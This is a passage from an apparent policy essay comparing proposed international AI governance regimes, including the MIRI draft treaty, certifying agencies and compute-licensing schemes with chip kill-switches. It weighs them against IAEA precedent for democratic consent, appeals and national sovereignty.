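Better drafting would fix some of the complaints. The treaty could let either Council member suspend an emergency change at once, and it could forbid the head to repeat that change. It could also require inspectors to decide within a week, give written reasons and refuse a run only if it broke a published rule. Without China's agreement, Congress could pass a statute forbidding the American member of the Council to approve a permanent change without a vote of both houses, much as the Senate required any amendment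 to the Chemical Weapons Convention to come back to it.

Expiry dates could also partly fix the problem with China's veto. Each cut could expire after two years unless both Council members renewed it, and the cap would then return to the number that legislatures had approved. In the example, the new president could restore the cap of 10^24 FLOP by refusing to renew the cut. But the restored cap would allow more capable models than it did two years earlier. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP before the cut.

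Addressing India's complaint would take bigger changes. Governments could give every member a vote on permanent changes, perhaps with separate majorities like those in the Montreal Protocol, or let each country decide whether to accept an amendment. Washington and Beijing might resist because either change would reduce their control. Governments could also remove the article on force, which the paper says might be left implicit. Then no country would have to endorse attacks on outsiders in advance, although a frightened government might still launch one.

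Under any version of the agreement, Congress could not raise the cap alone while the treaty remained in force, because neither country would have reason to accept a limit that the other could raise by itself. Sovereigntists who find this loss of control unacceptable should reject the treaty however it is drafted, while others should ask how long it would last and who could end it.

### The five questions

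The draft has no article on ratification, so each country would follow its own procedure. In the United States, a commitment this large should go to the Senate as a treaty, and both houses of Congress would have to pass laws to punish banned training and research. Consent at the start could therefore be strong there, though it would be weaker in a country that joined mainly to keep its access to chips or to avoid being treated as a threat.

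The power to change the rules is the draft's worst feature for self-rule. American legislators have no say in later changes unless Congress insists on it, and legislatures in other member countries can't block those changes.

National laws would apply most of the rules to companies and citizens, but foreign officials would also approve training runs and question researchers directly. Article VII mentions chips that the Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify how their owner was using them.

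American courts could review a prosecution or a seizure of chips under American law. No court has authority over the Council, and a country would have to bring any complaint against the Council to the Council itself. American voters could replace the president who appointed their member, but they would have no influence over the Chinese member.

Leaving the treaty would take a year, and the country would lose most of its capacity to train and run advanced AI, because the same chips are used for both. Even a company that had never broken the cap would lose the hardware it used to serve its customers.

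## Proposals for an international AI agency

The MIRI draft leaves the main decisions to a council that may never have more than two members. Other researchers propose a standing agency with its own staff and many member countries. Its powers might range from only writing safety standards to switching off chips in another country. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) sorts the proposed bodies into seven models, from those that build scientific agreement to those that enforce restrictions.

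Many of these proposals are far more detailed about technology than about who would be in charge. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement methods in eight proposals, including the MIRI draft. Seven would send inspectors to data centres, four would require an authority's approval before a training run, four include kill-switches for chips, and two would license developers or users. Only four set a compute cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so the loosest allows a training run a thousand times larger than the strictest. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not address who would operate such a system, how it would be governed or how its members would settle disputes, which are the first things a new sovereigntist would ask about.

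### From writing standards to disabling chips

An agency that only writes standards has the least power. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe an organisation that would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance later. They do not say who would appoint its leaders, how members would vote or who could appeal, and they admit it is unclear which procedures would make it both legitimate and effective. These omissions hardly matter while countries are free to ignore the standards. But Ho and colleagues also suggest that countries might restrict AI imports from places the organisation has not certified, which would make the standards hard to ignore.

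*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an agency that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country's own regulator would license training runs above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP, and the agency would check that the country had adequate laws and could enforce them. Members would not import AI products from uncertified countries and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

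Trager and colleagues say more about control of the agency, though they mostly list options. The board would include technical experts, civil society groups and governments with and without frontier AI, and it might reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries. It could elect staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. Members could weight votes by economic size, create permanent seats or decide by consensus. If votes followed GDP, the United States would have about a quarter of them, but with one vote for each UN member it would have about half of 1 per cent. In the section on the agency's governance, Trager and colleagues mention no way for a country to appeal a failed certification.

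Haydn Belfield, an AI policy researcher, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists it with three other institutions Belfield proposes: domestic rules tied to compute, an agreement on secure chips, and a frontier AI partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. Ansari's brief summary does not cover appointments, votes or appeals, so the IAEA's rules are the best guide to how Belfield's agency might work.

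*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would require audits of any developer above a compute threshold. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, the group behind the proposal, says the treaty would ideally cover military models too and would need both the United States and China. Governments control their own institutes, so voters have some influence over their own country's institute. But the paper's abstract does not say whether an American company would answer only to the American institute or to the whole network, how the institutes would vote, or who would hear an appeal.

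The "pause button" regime of Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, goes furthest, because it would put the control inside the chip. Under one of its mechanisms, each chip counts its operations against a licensed budget and, when the budget runs out, stops or slows sharply until its owner gets a new licence. A budget of 10^21 FLOP would last one H100 about 12 days at full speed, so an authority could halt a data centre by not renewing its licences. Al Ramiah and colleagues say this authority might be a national regulator or a treaty body. Their account of licensing does not cover who would appoint the authority, how it would vote or whether an owner could appeal.

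This power is partly hypothetical. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version that runs on the chip's existing firmware could be ready within a year, but a well-funded opponent might defeat it. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and the new chips another four years to spread, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

### The nuclear agency

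The IAEA was founded in 1957 and has a board of 35 governments. The outgoing board chooses 13 of them, including the ten it considers most advanced in nuclear technology, so the United States is sure of a seat. A conference of all the agency's members elects the other 22. Each board member has one vote and none has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the other members can outvote the United States. The board appoints the director general for four years, with the conference's approval. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions.

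IAEA inspectors can visit a country's nuclear sites only if it has signed an inspection agreement, which is separate from IAEA membership. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to sign one. Inspectors track the country's nuclear material with accounts, seals, cameras and scheduled visits. A further agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives them wider access, and each government decides whether to accept it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and allow inspections only at particular sites. Iran applied the protocol for some years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

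Even the strongest inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) depends on the government's cooperation. As Gomes (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the IAEA can seek a special inspection when it lacks the information to do its job. Under the standard agreement, it needs the country's consent for any access beyond the usual places. If the country refuses, the IAEA's board can declare the access essential and urgent, and can report a breach to the UN Security Council. In 1993 the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported the matter to the Security Council, but the inspectors did not get access to the sites.

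A country can seek arbitration for some disputes about its agreement, but not for a finding that it has broken the agreement. Companies cannot appeal to the agency.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers from inspections, but the United States volunteered to accept them, and the Senate approved the agreement in 1980. The agreement excludes facilities with "direct national security significance", and the United States alone decides which those are. It gives the International Atomic Energy Agency a list of eligible sites and can remove a site as it sees fit. The American version of the Additional Protocol has a similar exclusion, and Congress required a warrant where an owner refuses entry.

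A sovereigntist can accept most of this, since the IAEA has little authority over a country beyond what that country has separately granted. But this limit makes the IAEA a doubtful model for AI. Its inspectors have the strongest rights in countries without nuclear weapons and the weakest in countries that have them. An AI agency built the same way would have the least authority in the United States and China, where companies train the most advanced models. Trager and colleagues add that the great powers all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but their interests in regulating AI diverge.

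### An American company refused permission

Suppose an American company wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Its last model answered questions about biology so well that officials fear the next one could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company replies that answering questions is a long way from making a weapon, but the officials refuse permission. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the researcher Luca Righetti has also pointed out this gap.

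If the international agency only certifies national regulators, American officials would regulate American companies. Congress would first have to create the regulator, perhaps in the Commerce Department, as the three main bills before it propose. A company could sue in a federal court, which can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or goes beyond the statute. The president could replace the secretary of commerce, and Congress could change the law.

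Foreign pressure would come later, if Congress responded to the company's complaints by exempting it. The international agency might then decide that American law no longer met the standard and withdraw the United States' certificate, and other members would stop importing products that use American AI. In the stricter version of the plan, every member must write such bans into its own law to be certified, so a ban would take effect unless governments acted together to prevent it. Congress could still let the company train its model, but American exporters would lose sales abroad.

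This kind of pressure can change laws. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's regulator fell short of international safety standards, so Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States. Mexico's Congress amended its aviation law in 2023, partly to regain the country's safety rating, and the restriction ended that September. The United States could resist such pressure better than Mexico did, because other countries would be reluctant to give up American AI.

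Suppose instead that the officials work for a treaty body that issues licences itself, as the pause-button plan allows, and that its board resembles the IAEA's. An American court would probably dismiss a suit against the agency. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that international organisations have the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity does not cover commercial activity, but refusing a licence is regulation.

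The company would do better to sue the American government. If federal officials had to enforce the refusal by seizing chips or prosecuting someone, a judge could consider whether Congress may give such a decision to an international body, a question the court in *NRDC v. EPA* avoided. But if the chips stop working automatically when a licence expires, no American official has to act. The company may then have nobody to sue, and it would have no equivalent of the warrant that protects the owners of chemical plants.

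No elected official acting alone could reverse the agency's refusal to approve a training run. The president could tell the American board member to object, but that member would need 17 other votes for a majority on the 35-member board. Congress could declare the run legal, but the chips would not perform it without the agency's digital signature. Congress could also order American companies to make chips that don't require the signature, but that would take time and break the treaty.

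### Safeguards and what they cost

Governments could make a licensing agency more accountable, though every safeguard would make it slower or easier to evade. They could start by limiting its authority to training runs above a stated size and to a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of human control. Without limits, governments might use the licences for other purposes. Gomes cites the researcher Jai Vipra's warning that hardware controls would let governments shut down computing they find inconvenient. But with these limits, the agency could not act on a danger missing from the list, or on a dangerous model below the size limit, until governments amended the treaty.

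Legislatures could insist on approving any new power for an AI agency. The US Senate did this when it approved the IAEA's founding statute in 1957. Amendments to that statute bind every member once two thirds have accepted them, so the Senate required each one to be submitted for its approval. It added that the United States would leave the IAEA if an amendment took effect after the Senate had voted it down.

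Such votes can take years. The United States signed its Additional Protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until 2009. Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, and at that pace a threshold would have changed about 60 times over those 11 years. It seems sensible to let an agency move a threshold within a range that legislatures have approved, and to require a new vote before the agency gets a new kind of power, such as a kill-switch.

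If the agency had to publish its reasons, the company could answer them, and legislators could more easily see whether the agency was protecting the public or favouring a competitor. Full reasons, however, might reveal trade secrets or explain how a model could help someone make a pathogen. The agency could publish a summary and show the rest to the company and a judge with security clearance, but the public would then have to take the most important evidence on trust.

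Companies could also have a right to appeal to an independent tribunal, and Gomes would let civil society groups bring challenges. The Security Council accepted weaker review under pressure. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled a measure that froze the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's terrorism list, because he had no chance to defend himself. The next year the Council created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list.

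The risks of an appeal depend on whether the refusal stays in force while the tribunal decides. If the tribunal suspends it, the company could finish a hundred-day training run before the judgement and would have the model even if it lost. If the refusal stays in force, a company with a good case falls behind its competitors. Keeping the refusal in force but giving the tribunal 30 days to decide would limit both risks.

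The right to appeal would be of little use if the treaty set an impossible standard of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, with Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute says current tests cannot certify a system as safe. Under Miotti and Wasil's rule, an agency could therefore refuse almost any large training run, and the tribunal would probably have to uphold the refusal.

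Gomes also wants the agency's mandates to expire unless governments renew them, which would provide the renewable consent that democratic objectors demand. But a government under investigation might block the renewal. In 2015 the Security Council created a temporary body to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the body blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack, and in November Russia ended its work by vetoing an extension. If each legislature renewed only its own country's membership, no government could close the agency for everyone, though the agency might lose an essential member at any renewal date.

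For remote shutdowns, Gomes would require digital signatures from several parties, so that no single government could turn off another's chips. An emergency shutdown would then have to wait for those signatures. If licences expired and each renewal needed every party's signature, any one party could stop a company by withholding its own, which is the reverse of what Gomes intends.

### The five questions

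The licensing agency would probably start with stronger democratic consent than the certifying agency, because it would need a treaty and an American statute, and so the Senate and the House would presumably both vote on it. Trager and colleagues think countries could set up a certifying agency without a treaty. American regulators might then join it without a vote in Congress. A sovereigntist should ask for that vote, even though the certifying agency is the milder of the two.

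Either board could tighten its rules later unless its founding documents prevented it. Under certification, Congress could reject a new standard and accept the loss of trade, but a licensing agency could apply a new rule to the next American application without waiting for Congress.

A certifying agency would have no direct power over companies, although it could monitor them for governments that asked. A licensing agency would decide what each company may train, and with licensed chips it could enforce its decisions without help from national police or courts.

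American courts, the president and Congress could all overrule an American regulator, but only the member governments together could remove the certifying agency's leaders. Under direct licensing, a company could appeal only to the board, or to a tribunal if the treaty created one. Such an agency might still pass Buchanan and Keohane's test of legitimacy, which does not require that one country's voters be able to reverse a decision.

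A country that left the certification system would lose export markets and perhaps its supply of new chips, but its existing data centres would keep working. If it left the licensing system and its chips had 12-day budgets, data centres running at full speed would stop within two weeks unless its engineers could break the lock.
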